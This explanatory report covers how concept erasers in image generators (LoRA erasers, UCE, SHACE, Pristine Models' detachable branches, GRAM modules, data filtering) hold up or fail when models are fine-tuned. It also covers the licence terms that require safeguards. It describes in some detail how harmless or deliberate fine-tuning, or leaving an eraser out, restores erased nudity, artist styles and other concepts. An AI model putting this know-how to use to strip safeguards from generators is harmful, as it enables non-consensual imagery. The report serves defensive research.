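| SDD as a LoRA, set aside and put back | 3.7% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

When the LoRA eraser stayed attached during fine-tuning, the rate rose almost fourfold with ESD and almost eightfold with SDD. Setting it aside prevented most of that rise. The fall from 3.7% to 1.8% doesn't mean that fine-tuning improved the SDD eraser. Kim and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from small differences, because the detector makes mistakes. Training on cartoons also slightly lowered the rate for the model with no eraser.

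The Danbooru pictures did the most damage in every row where the eraser was present during training. They are also the closest of the three sets to the erased concept, and Kim and colleagues report that the effect grows with that similarity.

People who aren't trying to generate nudity can be affected too. For prompts with no sexual content, the detector flagged 1% of pictures from the SDD LoRA before fine-tuning. With the eraser attached during training on Danbooru, this rose to 19%, above the 14% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with no eraser. Setting the eraser aside during training and putting it back afterwards kept the rate at 1%.

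The results for Van Gogh's style show the same pattern but are harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues requested ten of his famous paintings by title and used a CLIP score to measure how closely the pictures matched the titles. The base model scored 0.313, and the ESD LoRA lowered the score to 0.171. After fine-tuning, the score averaged 0.199 if the eraser had been attached during training and 0.165 if it had been set aside. In their sample pictures, the style visibly returned when the eraser had been attached, but in a simplified cartoon form that kept the score low, so the score probably understates the recovery.

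Setting the eraser aside during fine-tuning can't make up for a weak erasure. Kim and colleagues also trained an ESD LoRA to erase a broad category of harmful images, and a classifier still judged 41.4% of the generated images inappropriate before any fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the average was 66.6% when the eraser had been attached and 48.7% when it had been set aside.

Kim and colleagues did not test a merged LoRA eraser separately. But if the eraser's weights stay frozen while a new adapter trains, merging does not change the model's output, so the new adapter would get the same training updates. The figures for an attached eraser are therefore the best available guide to a merged one. But a user who fine-tunes all the weights of a merged model can change the erasure directly.

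### Why the new adapter learns the inverse

Kim and colleagues explain the loss by looking at what the new adapter learns. Let W₀ be the base model's weights, ΔW_safe the eraser's change, and ΔW_ft the change that the new adapter learns with the eraser attached. The fine-tuned model is then

W = W₀ + ΔW_safe + ΔW_ft

Training rewards the whole sum for predicting the new pictures well, and it has no term for keeping the eraser's effect. Suppose that W₀ + D would fit the new pictures best. With the eraser attached, the adapter that achieves this is

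ΔW_ft = D − ΔW_safe

An adapter trained with the eraser on contains the new style, D, and the exact opposite of the eraser, −ΔW_safe. If the eraser is off during training, the adapter only has to learn D, and turning the eraser back on gives W₀ + ΔW_safe + D.

In the single-layer example, the base model has a Van Gogh entry of 2 and the eraser lowers it to 0.2. Suppose the new cartoons have some bold outlines like those in Van Gogh's paintings, and the layer handles those outlines best when the entry is 2.

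| Eraser during training | What the new adapter adds | Entry with eraser and adapter loaded | Entry with adapter alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached | 1.8 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Set aside | 0 | 0.2 | 2 |

Real training is unlikely to cancel an eraser this precisely. It may stop early, and the new pictures may do little to restore some parts of the concept. This would explain why the rates in Kim and colleagues' tests rose but stayed below the base model's.

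The paper offers two pieces of evidence for its account. First, nudity returned early in fine-tuning, before the pictures had taken on the cartoon style. Second, subtracting the new adapter from the base model reduced nudity somewhat, even with prompts for nudity, just as subtracting the eraser had increased it. The only results shown for this second test are sample pictures.

For the third test, Kim and colleagues trained two adapters on five photographs of sneakers, one with the eraser attached and one without it. They then loaded each adapter on the base model without the eraser and gave the model an explicit prompt. The model produced harmful pictures 62% of the time with the adapter trained alongside the eraser, and 32% of the time with the other. The last column of the table would lead us to expect this difference, but the result comes from one subject and one prompt.

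A harmless adapter trained with an eraser attached can also cause side effects for other people. If someone trains a sneaker adapter with a nudity eraser attached and shares only the sneaker file, a stranger who loads it on the ordinary base model may get more nudity than the base model would produce alone. The file's creator would have no reason to suspect this. Training with the eraser off avoids the problem, so it is better even for users who never intend to share the eraser.

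### Someone has to put the eraser back

Modular LoRA relies on the eraser being detachable, which also lets an unwilling user leave it out. Detaching the eraser helps a willing user during training, but afterwards the model has no protection until the user reloads the eraser. A user who forgets is left with a fine-tuned base model, which showed exposed body parts in 50.8% of pictures in Kim and colleagues' tests, much worse than if the eraser had stayed attached throughout.

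The average result therefore depends on the share of users, q, who remember. With the ESD eraser it is

average rate = q · 6.1% + (1 − q) · 50.8%

This equals the 17.1% for an attached eraser when q is about 0.75. If fewer than three-quarters of users put the eraser back, a developer would do better to tell them all to leave it attached. For SDD the threshold is about 44%, because SDD lost more of its effect when it stayed attached. Training software could detach the eraser at the start and reload it at the end, so that users don't have to remember.

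A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can make sure that q is 1 by training each customer's adapter on the base model alone, then attaching the eraser to every request that uses the adapter, so the customer never handles the eraser. Kim and colleagues consider such services one of the main uses for their method, since filters on uploaded pictures will not catch harmless ones. They report that fine-tuning an erased model on photographs of a person's face could lead it to produce nude pictures of that person, which would harm someone who may not know the model exists.

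The service would still need to test the new adapter and the eraser together, because they act on the same weights. With the Danbooru pictures, the rate for the ESD eraser rose from 4.5% to 8.5% even though the adapter and eraser had been trained separately. The protection ends if the service lets customers download their adapters and run them on a public base model.

Setting the eraser aside doesn't seem to make the new adapter less effective. When Kim and colleagues taught the model a new subject from a few photographs, its pictures resembled the subject about as closely with their method as with ordinary fine-tuning. A developer who wants to distribute one merged file can get the same benefit by training the new style on the base model first and merging the eraser last. But anyone who fine-tunes that file again will be training with the eraser already merged.

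### Erasures that users cannot set aside

In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026), Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues studied this situation with seven methods that change the model's own weights. They erased celebrities, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object and several categories of unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and repeated some of the tests on version 2.1.

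They fine-tuned each erased model on other concepts of the same general kind. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained the model on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities. They then prompted each model for the erased concepts. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier found those concepts, for four of the seven methods on version 1.4.

| Method | Celebrities, before → after | Objects, before → after | Unsafe content, before → after |
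|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

ESD lost nearly all of its effect on celebrities and objects. MACE is the closest of these methods to a merged eraser, since it combines many LoRAs into one set of weights. It kept objects erased, but almost two-fifths of the pictures generated from prompts for an erased celebrity showed that person again.

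Unified Concept Editing (UCE) held up best. It calculates a direct change to the cross-attention weights so that a person's name has the same effect as a general term such as "a celebrity". Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that this works well for concepts closely tied to a name. UCE's results on unsafe content also barely changed, but it had left 64.9% of those pictures unsafe before fine-tuning, so there was little erasure to undo.

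Kim and colleagues had found a milder result for a similar combination. When they merged ESD into the model's weights and then trained a LoRA on Pokémon pictures, the share of images that a classifier labeled explicit fell from 9.2% to 8.9%. The training pictures may explain the difference, since Pokémon have little in common with nudity, while pictures of ten celebrities teach a model a lot about drawing famous faces.

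Suriyakumar and colleagues also found erased objects in pictures whose prompts didn't mention them, such as an automobile in response to a prompt for an airplane. The rate was below 1% for every method, but users couldn't avoid the problem by choosing prompts carefully.

They try to explain recovery with a simplified linear model of a generator. In this model, the training signal that restores the concept is at least

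2√(1 − α_t) · √γ

where α_t falls as the amount of noise rises, and γ measures the overlap between the erased concept and the new training data. They conclude that any overlap brings back some of the concept. The formula does not establish this, because they define γ as the smallest eigenvalue of P_S P_C P_S, where P_S and P_C are projections onto the directions of the new data and of the concept. That eigenvalue is zero unless both sets of directions fill the entire space, and then the formula guarantees only that the signal is at least zero. Their experiments are much stronger evidence than the proof.

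Newer generators have the same weakness. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning partly reversed safety edits on FLUX as well as on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Kim and colleagues saw a similar effect in FLUX.1 Dev with no added eraser. When prompted for an artist's signature, the released model drew one in only 3% of portraits. After they fine-tuned it on Pokémon pictures, which contain no signatures, it drew one in 25%.

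### Recovery after learning one dog

*Erased but Recoverable* uses training pictures much further from the erased concepts. It erased guns, nudity and Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then taught each erased model to draw a particular dog from four photographs, using three common fine-tuning methods: DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion. The table shows how often ordinary prompts for the erased concept still produced it, with the range across the three methods.

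| Eraser | Van Gogh before | Van Gogh after | Nudity before | Nudity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 6–10% | 44% | 34–57% |
| UCE | 2% | 2–6% | 28% | 53–58% |
| SPM | 42% | 50% | 44% | 52–60% |
| ResAlign | 8% | 8–10% | 12% | 12–14% |
| SHACE | 0% | 0–6% | 2% | 2–6% |

Fine-tuning on four photographs of a dog brought back Van Gogh far less than fine-tuning on Suriyakumar and colleagues' pictures brought back celebrities. The Van Gogh rates are all multiples of two percentage points, which suggests about fifty test pictures, so some of these changes may reflect only one or two pictures. UCE's rate for nudity roughly doubled, however, which fits the suggestion that UCE is most durable for concepts tied to a name.

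The SPM changed by only 8 points on Van Gogh, but it had started at 42%. Lyu and colleagues' tests had already left some doubt about how completely it removes its targets. When the researchers used prompts optimised to recover the style, the SPM failed 90% of the time both before and after fine-tuning. A weak erasure can therefore look durable because fine-tuning has little to undo.

The last two methods in the table are designed to survive fine-tuning. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, introduced ResAlign, which accounts for later fine-tuning during erasure. *Erased but Recoverable* introduced SHACE. Its developers first fine-tuned the base model on unrelated subjects to find attention heads, small units within the attention layers, whose output hardly changed. They then froze 30 of these heads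 during erasure. They reasoned that later fine-tuning tends to return such heads to their original behaviour, so an erasure stored there would not last.

Freezing heads limited the return of guns after DreamBooth training, with the rate rising from 0% to 6%, compared with 0% to 34% without frozen heads. But freezing 30 heads at random did about as well on ordinary prompts, with a rise from 2% to 4%. Choosing the heads carefully mattered more for prompts optimised to recover guns, where the rate after fine-tuning was 16% with SHACE and 42% with random heads. SHACE changes the model's own weights, so a developer who uses it cannot set the eraser aside.

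Fine-tuning does not always defeat an attached eraser. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) fine-tuned several erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in ten stages, starting with pictures close to the erased concept and moving further away. One of the erasers was Receler, an adapter that Huang and colleagues trained against prompts optimised to bring the concept back. With Receler, a classifier never detected Van Gogh's style after it was erased, and it detected an erased golf ball in at most 20% of pictures. With ESD-u, another of the erasers, detection reached 71.4% for Van Gogh and 75.0% for the golf ball. These results cover only two concepts, but they suggest that how developers train an eraser matters as well as whether it stays attached.

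ESD-x, the cross-attention version of ESD, also kept Van Gogh below 20% throughout. In Lu and colleagues' tests, however, ESD-x was easier to defeat than ESD-u when they searched for inputs that bring a concept back. An eraser can therefore resist fine-tuning well but resist such inputs poorly, so a developer has to test for both.

Aladawi and colleagues then tried to harden the erased models with about six minutes of extra training, which avoided the directions in the weights that the model uses for visually similar things. For ESD-u, hardening lowered the peak for Van Gogh from 71.4% to 28.6%, just under their 30% threshold for counting a concept as revived. The golf ball still came back, though later, so their claim that hardening guarantees that fine-tuning can't undo an erasure is too strong.

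### When someone retrains the concept on purpose

All of these tests use pictures that leave out the erased concept. A person who wants Van Gogh's style can instead train on Van Gogh's paintings. *Erased but Recoverable* acknowledges that neither SHACE nor any other existing method that changes a model's weights offers a general guarantee against this. How much of the concept returns depends on the training pictures, the method and how long training lasts. Kim and colleagues suspect that the weakness may be unavoidable, because training makes a model better at reproducing whatever pictures it receives.

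Retraining matters most when a developer has merged the eraser and kept the base model private, because users then can't switch to the original.

Reattaching the eraser after fine-tuning may not stop users who train an erased concept back in. Suppose a customer of a fine-tuning service uploads Van Gogh's paintings, and the new adapter adds 1 to the style entry in the single-layer example. With the eraser reattached, the entry is 2 + 1 − 1.8 = 1.2, six times the 0.2 that the eraser alone would leave. The service can inspect the uploaded pictures and refuse some, which Kim and colleagues consider relatively easy for harmful material. Recognising a painter's style is harder, especially in imitations.

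## Releasing a model without its unsafe part

An eraser leaves the unwanted concept in the base model, so a user can get the concept back by leaving the eraser out, and further training can revive it. A developer training a new generator can instead confine the unwanted knowledge to a separate part of the network, called a detachable unsafe branch, during training. Deleting that branch before release makes the model safer.

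In the single-layer example, suppose training produces a main part, diag(0.2, 1), and an unsafe branch, diag(1.8, 0), and the layer adds their outputs. For the input (1, 1), the two designs compare as follows:

| Design | Output with the extra part | Output without it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model plus eraser | (0.2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Main part plus unsafe branch | (2, 1) | (0.2, 1) |

A developer can train an image generator with a detachable branch, which is meant to keep most knowledge of an unsafe concept out of the main part, and then release only the main part. Users have no eraser to omit or reverse, and no public base model to use instead. Merging a private eraser into a private base model puts users in a similar position, but that base model learned the concept in full before the developer suppressed it. Real networks may not separate the concept cleanly, so the protection from a detachable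 branch depends on how much of the concept the main part still learns.

### How Pristine Models split the prompt

Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Pristine Models*, built an image generator of this kind at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Adobe Research. They wanted to keep what a model can learn from pictures that contain something unwanted, since such pictures also contain useful examples of lighting, materials and composition. In their main experiments they labelled ordinary objects "unsafe" to test the method. If teapots are restricted, training on a picture of a bronze teapot works like this:

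1. A language model splits the caption into two texts. One says that the object is a teapot. The other describes an unnamed object made of bronze on a wooden table.
2. The software encodes the two texts separately, so that the word "teapot" can't affect the encoding of the second text.
3. Each attention layer has three branches with their own weights: shared, safe and unsafe. The shared branch processes the description of the unnamed object, and the unsafe branch processes the text that names the teapot. For a picture of something permitted, the safe branch would process the name instead.
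4. The layer adds the changes from the two active branches to its description of the picture.
5. The usual training loss adjusts the weights.

The fourth step is

x ← x + Δx_shared + Δx_mode

where x is the network's internal description of the half-finished picture, Δx_shared is the change from the shared branch, and Δx_mode is the change from the safe or unsafe branch. After training, the unsafe branch can be deleted. If a user then asks for a teapot, the word goes to the safe branch, which never learned what it means.

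The loss has no term that penalises the shared branch for learning the shape of a teapot. Sundara Rajan and colleagues expect the unsafe branch to learn the shape because only that branch receives the word "teapot".

An experiment with handwritten digits illustrates the idea. Digits 0 to 4 are treated as safe and 5 to 9 as unsafe, and only the unsafe digits have thick strokes in the training data. A caption such as "a thick digit 9" becomes "a digit 9" for the unsafe branch and "a thick digit" for the shared branch. Without the unsafe branch, the trained model can draw a thick 4, a combination absent from its training data, but it doesn't draw a 9. A model trained only on the safe digits would have had no examples of thick strokes.

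How the captions are split determines what the released model can do. When the researchers moved the word "bronze" from the shared text to the restricted text, the model became worse at making bronze dogs. A developer who wanted to restrict Van Gogh's style would also have to decide which words belong in the restricted text. If the shared text mentioned thick, swirling brushstrokes, the shared branch could learn much of the style without receiving the painter's name.

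### A model allowed to draw only dogs

The first large test used ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The researchers treated 131 categories as safe, nearly all of them dogs and related animals, and the other 869 as unsafe. They trained three versions of Stable Diffusion's main network from scratch. They then used a classifier to check whether each generated picture showed what the prompt named. They also measured FID, here the distance from real photographs (lower is better), and VQAScore, which measures how well pictures match the whole prompt (higher is better).

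| Version | Safe things recognised | Unsafe things recognised | FID, safe things | VQAScore, safe things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 82% | 67% | 7.92 | 0.68 |
| Trained on safe pictures only | 80% | 2% | 10.72 | 0.48 |
| Pristine, unsafe branch removed | 81% | 0% | 8.35 | 0.63 |

The Pristine model suppressed the unsafe categories as effectively as the model that never saw them, and its pictures of dogs were almost as good as those of the model trained on everything. When the researchers replaced the safe branch with the unsafe one, the classifier recognised unsafe things in 42% of pictures and the requested dogs in only 4%. Most of the restricted knowledge was therefore in the unsafe branch, and anyone who obtained a leaked copy of it could restore much of what the developer had removed.

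People can also describe a thing without naming it. For these prompts, the rate was 2.82% for the Pristine model, 2.80% for the safe-only model and 32.30% for the full model. In one sample, a description of a coffee pot produced a dog. For prompts from an automated attack called Ring-A-Bell, the rate was 3.91% for the Pristine model, 1.73% for the safe-only model and 33.14% for the full model.

A home user could also skip the software that splits prompts and send the whole prompt to the shared branch. On MMJiT, a newer network design, this raised the rate for unsafe things only from 0% to 0.52%, so the safeguard doesn't depend on the user running that software.

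Dogs are a convenient safe set because they resemble one another and look different from most of the restricted objects. When the researchers instead chose 150 safe categories at random, the classifier recognised the requested safe category in 54% of the Pristine model's pictures, about the same as for the safe-only model (55%) and well below the full model (71%). The Pristine model's pictures were still much closer to real photographs than the safe-only model's (FID of 11.44 against 18.32), and its unsafe rate stayed low, at 2%.

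Adding the branches to a finished model worked less well. The researchers took an MMJiT model trained on everything, replaced its attention layers with branched ones and trained it again on the same pictures. The classifier no longer recognised unsafe things, but the model scored 0.54 on a measure of how much of the variety in real pictures of those things it could still cover, compared with 0.22 for a model that had the branches from the start. The researchers suggest that the new attention layers had to fit a network that already held the unwanted knowledge, and relearned some of it.

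### Eleven restricted categories in web pictures

The researchers then trained on CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned pictures from the web. They restricted eleven categories, including weapons, fictional characters and famous artworks, as well as harmless ones such as dogs and blue jeans. A multimodal model, which reads both pictures and text, tagged about 38% of the collection as containing at least one restricted category.

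Web pictures often show many things at once, so the CC12M version can't send a single name to a safe branch and everything else to the shared one. It has only a shared branch and an unsafe branch. Once the unsafe branch is removed, generation takes no more computing than in an ordinary model, and users don't need to split their prompts.

The table shows how often each model produced a restricted thing on request. It also gives each model's scores on two public image-generation tests, DPG-Bench and PRISM-Bench, excluding prompts for restricted things.

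| Version | Restricted things produced | DPG-Bench | PRISM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 29.06% | 84.21 | 5.59 |
| Trained on safe pictures only | 0.11% | 79.30 | 4.79 |
| Pristine, unsafe branch removed | 1.63% | 82.31 | 5.02 |

The Pristine model regained about three-fifths of the quality that the safe-only model lost on DPG-Bench, but less than a third on PRISM-Bench. It also produced restricted content for about 44 of 2,695 requests, compared with about three for the safe-only model. The true rates for these two models and the full model may be higher, because the automated judge counted only definite successes. In a separate test, the Pristine model produced copyrighted characters 5.22% of the time, compared with 1.17% for the safe-only model and 33.03% for the full model.

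A plausible cause of these leaks is that the shared branch and the rest of the retained network also trained on the restricted pictures, even though the shared text didn't name the restricted content. In an ImageNet test with MMJiT, the researchers trained an ordinary model on all the pictures but removed the restricted names from the captions. Given descriptions that didn't name the restricted thing, this model still produced it 29.84% of the time, compared with 6.20% for the Pristine model. Removing the name therefore did little to stop the model from learning what the thing looked like. The unsafe branch absorbed much, but not all, of that knowledge.

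Sample pictures suggest that the method can suppress specific paintings, including Van Gogh's *Starry Night Over the Rhône*. The researchers did not test whether it can suppress a painter's whole style, which is harder to separate from ordinary properties such as colour and texture.

### Leaving the pictures out of training

A developer can also filter out the restricted pictures before training, as in the safe-only models, so there is no unsafe branch to leak. Whether a detachable branch is worth the extra work depends partly on how many pictures the filter would remove.

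In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) found no measurable loss of quality from filtering. They trained the same generator on collections with different shares of unsafe pictures, then tested each version with 10,000 prompts, nine-tenths of which were written to elicit unsafe content.

| Unsafe pictures in training | Unsafe pictures produced |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
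| 5.0% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Only 1.2% of the pictures in the unfiltered collection were unsafe, so filtering removed about 96,000 of nearly eight million. In the CC12M test of Pristine Models, filtering removed 38% of the collection, and quality fell. The two results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that a detachable branch is most useful when the restricted categories are large. A single painter is a tiny category. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) counted about 213,000 Van Gogh images in a training collection of billions, and leaving them out would probably barely affect general quality.

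However, the filter would have to be very thorough. Verma and colleagues compared how often artists and faces appeared in the training data with how well Stable Diffusion models imitated them, and estimated that imitation begins at around 200 to 600 images. A filter that caught 94% of the Van Goghs would miss nearly 12,800, and it would have to catch more than 99.9% to leave fewer than 200. The threshold is only an estimate because the researchers compared concepts in existing models instead of training new models on different numbers of images.

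A model may still produce unwanted pictures after every such picture is removed from its training data. In Friedrich and colleagues' tests, 16.6% of generated pictures were unsafe even with no known unsafe pictures in training. When they trained only on pictures that four separate classifiers all rated safe, the rate was still 13.6%. They suspect that the model combines harmless things it has learned into something harmful. A Pristine model is designed to combine what it has learned. For example, it can draw thick versions of digits it has seen only in thin strokes. It might also approximate Van Gogh's style from permitted elements such as swirling lines, thick paint and yellow stars.

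Ordinary prompts produced unsafe pictures about 1% of the time at every level of contamination, so filtering mainly protected against people trying to get unsafe content.

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that child-safety organisations recommend. It removes pictures of children from training collections that also contain adult sexual content, so that a model can't combine the two. For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers used a harmless stand-in, children wearing glasses. The best of more than 20 automated detection methods found 94% of the pictures of children, so it would miss millions in a collection of billions of images. Filtering made the stand-in images harder to produce, but a persistent user could still produce them, and further training removed most of the added difficulty.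 The researchers concluded that current filters give limited protection when users can only send prompts and none when users have the model's weights.

Filtering also changed pictures of related things. The women generated for the prompt "mother" looked older, and one filtered model was worse at generating playgrounds. Pristine Models are meant to avoid such losses by also training on the restricted pictures.

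A detachable branch also relies on detection, because the developer has to identify restricted pictures before sending them there. In the CC12M design, any restricted picture that the tagging model misses trains the shared branch as though the picture were safe.

### Modules in language models

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built language models with a similar division. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for each restricted subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Text on a restricted subject always trains that subject's module and only sometimes trains the main network. A developer can then switch off or delete the module. The researchers mention deleting modules before an open-weight release as one possible use of the method.

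GRAM may handle missing labels better than filtering does. When the researchers labelled only half of the training text, they let the unlabelled text train the main network and all the modules. With the modules switched off, the main network was much worse at the restricted subjects than a model trained on filtered text, which is the goal. The researchers suggest that once a module has begun to specialise, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text. The CC12M version of Pristine Models would not get this benefit because it sends untagged pictures only through the shared branch.

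Separate modules also let a hosted service give different customers different abilities. A Pristine model has a single unsafe branch for all its restricted categories, so a provider could not restore famous artworks for a museum without also restoring weapons. With one module per subject, the provider could restore only the artworks. The researchers also found that a module can be partly applied, like a LoRA, and that its subject returns gradually as the scale rises from 0 to 1.

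The GRAM researchers also tested ordinary LoRAs as removable parts. They trained a main model on filtered text, froze it, and trained a LoRA on each restricted subject. With complete labels, this worked about as well as GRAM, though performance generally fell when several LoRAs ran together. The developer of an image generator could do the same with a painting style by training the base model without Van Gogh pictures and keeping a private Van Gogh LoRA for approved customers. Unlike the shared branch of a Pristine model, this base model would learn nothing from the restricted pictures.

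### What users could train back in

Sundara Rajan and colleagues did not test what happens when someone fine-tunes a Pristine model after its unsafe branch is removed. They describe detaching the branch when the model runs and do not discuss releasing the remaining weights. The method's value for open-weight releases is therefore unproven. Because the retained network also trained on the restricted pictures, it might regain the ability to produce them more easily than a model trained only on safe ones. Researchers could check this by fine-tuning both models on the same harmless pictures and comparing the results.

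The closest evidence comes from language models. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned models on small samples of the text they had restricted. In one experiment, this was children's stories on certain topics, such as encounters with aliens. Each score below is the fraction of its training an ordinary model had completed when it predicted such stories as well as the model being scored, so 1 means the end of training.

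| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM, modules removed | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtered training text | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning applied to a finished model | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Restricted subjects were about as hard to recover after removing the modules as after filtering, and much harder than after trying to make a finished model forget them. This is encouraging for detachable branches in image generators, but the fine-tuning samples were small. The researchers expect that someone with much more data or computing power could partly recover the subjects even from a filtered model.

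Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken the effect of filtering in image generators. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered model on attractive pictures that all four classifiers rated safe, its unsafe rate on the same test rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suggest that the model may have become better at making realistic pictures of everything. It remained safer than the models trained on unsafe pictures, but by a smaller margin.

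A user can also teach a model something it has never seen. Creţu and colleagues demonstrated this with Sprigatito, a Pokémon that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. They treated the model as perfectly filtered for Sprigatito, and no prompt they tried produced it. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of the character, 87 of 100 images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses, as requested.

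Painting styles are just as easy to add. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a generator on about nine million photographs after filtering out nearly all the art. They then trained a LoRA for each of 17 artists on 9 to 50 of that artist's paintings. 76.2% of participants preferred the new model's imitation of the style to that of Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the training data may not be enough to protect an artist's style.

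Removing the Van Gogh branch would still stop people from getting his style just by typing his name, and it would prevent accidental imitations. Someone who wanted the style would have to collect paintings and train a LoRA, or find one that someone else had shared. Once such a LoRA is public, adding the style takes about as little effort as leaving out an eraser.

### Restrictions that come later

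A developer must choose the restricted concepts before training begins. This suits categories such as weapons, but not a painter who objects after the model's release. Adding that painter to the unsafe branch would require relabelling the pictures and repeating the training. Sundara Rajan and colleagues therefore present their method as a complement to later erasure and to checks at generation time. A provider can add an eraser for that painter to its hosted service, but people who have already downloaded the model can keep using their copies without it.

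Most people who make erasers can't use this design, because they don't train base models. A hobbyist with a consumer graphics card can train an eraser for Stable Diffusion, but can't change which pictures the model's developers used or where the model stored what it learned from them.

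## Licences, platform rules and laws on optional safety modules

Most people who make erasers depend on others to load them. Contracts, platform rules and laws can give people a reason to load a safeguard even when the software doesn't require it.

A company might say that its model "comes with safeguards" in any of four situations, which offer very different protection.

| Arrangement | Example with a Van Gogh eraser | How someone avoids it |
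|---|---|---|
| Available | The developer publishes the file beside the model | By doing nothing |
| On by default | A home app loads the file when it starts | By changing a setting |
| Required by contract | The model's licence obliges users to load it | By breaking the licence |
| Technically enforced | A hosted service attaches it to every request | By finding a prompt that gets past it, or using another generator |

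A model can come with both a default filter and a licence, as Stable Diffusion did. If a licence requires the eraser, a user can still leave it out, but risks losing the licence or facing a legal claim if anyone finds out.

### What Black Forest Labs requires of FLUX users

Black Forest Labs relies on a contract for the FLUX models that people can download, many of which carry the label [dev]. In Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]*, the announcement of an image-editing model, the company said that its non-commercial licence for FLUX.1 [dev] models now required content filters or manual review. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*, which accompanies copies of the newer FLUX.2 [klein] 9B, sets out this choice in more detail. A user must do one of the following:

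- run filters to prevent the creation or spread of unlawful or infringing content, which can be filters that Black Forest Labs supplies
- make sure that pictures undergo a review for such content before anyone shares or displays them, even privately.

Businesses need a different licence to build a downloaded model into their own product. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX [dev] Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2025) offers the same choice between filters and review, but gives the company more control.

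| | Non-commercial licence, v2.1 | Commercial terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Hobbyists, researchers, charities, and companies that are only testing | Businesses that offer the model inside their own app |
| Who chooses the filters | The user | The business, unless Black Forest Labs requires particular ones |
| Reports to Black Forest Labs | Not required | Usage data, such as the number of images |
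| Sharing the weights | Allowed for non-commercial purposes, with the licence attached | Not allowed |
| When the licence ends | The user must stop using the model | The business must stop using the model and delete it |

Black Forest Labs also says it may contact known deployers at random to check that they have filters or manual review in place. Businesses have more reason to expect a check than home users do. A business has bought a licence and reports how many images it makes, so Black Forest Labs knows whom to check. It has no list of the people who run FLUX on their own computers, and would find it hard to check what they load.

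The commercial terms are also the easiest place to require an eraser. Black Forest Labs reserves the right to require businesses to use filtering controls that it provides or endorses. If the company endorsed an eraser for a particular cartoon character, it could arguably require every commercial customer to load that eraser. The customer would still control the software, but could lose its paid licence for not complying.

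### Whom the licence reaches

The non-commercial licence applies to anyone who downloads, uses, shares or modifies the model. People who pass the weights on have to include the licence, so it also covers those who receive them. But Kamachee and colleagues' objection to Stable Diffusion's usage terms still applies, because the licence ends automatically when someone breaks it, but their copy of the model keeps working.

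The licence gives no rights to third parties, and only Black Forest Labs can enforce it. A woman who appears in a fake nude therefore cannot sue the user for breaking the licence, although she may have other legal claims.

Developers who build on FLUX also have limited power to bind their own users. A developer who merges an eraser into FLUX and shares the result can add terms to the merged version, perhaps forbidding users to subtract the eraser. But under the licence, those terms can't restrict anyone's use of the original FLUX model, which people can download instead.

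A separate clause bans users from removing or getting around protections that Black Forest Labs uses with the model, and from enabling functions that the model disables. If the company supplied its own eraser as a separate file, a user who detached it would probably break this rule. It is less clear that a user who never loaded the file would be "removing" anything. The part about protections would not cover a hobbyist's eraser, since Black Forest Labs doesn't use it. The clause might cover someone who fine-tunes a model to bring back a concept the company had erased from the weights.

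An erasure adapter alone probably wouldn't satisfy the filter requirement. The licence covers measures that prevent the creation of content, so an eraser could count as part of a filter. But the filter must address unlawful and infringing content in general, and an eraser stops only the concept its developer chose. A Van Gogh eraser would contribute almost nothing, because the copyright in his paintings expired long ago. Erasers for modern characters would help more, but they wouldn't stop unlawful images unrelated to characters.

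The licence sets no maximum leak rate, so a user with a weak filter could still claim to comply. A user who chooses review instead needs no filter, and at home the reviewer may be the person who requested the picture. The licence separately forbids people to generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, even if they review the output, but review doesn't stop the model from making them.

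### Image-editing tools on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the company that develops the Diffusers library, also runs the main website for sharing open models. Users can publish small web apps there, called Spaces, which let visitors run a model in their browser. Whoever publishes a Space decides which safeguards it includes. Visitors can't remove them, so a publisher who attached an eraser would be enforcing it.

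The platform's content policy prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent. In July 2026, *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) examined how well Spaces complied with that policy. Bouchaud and Semenzin wrote the report for AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology companies.

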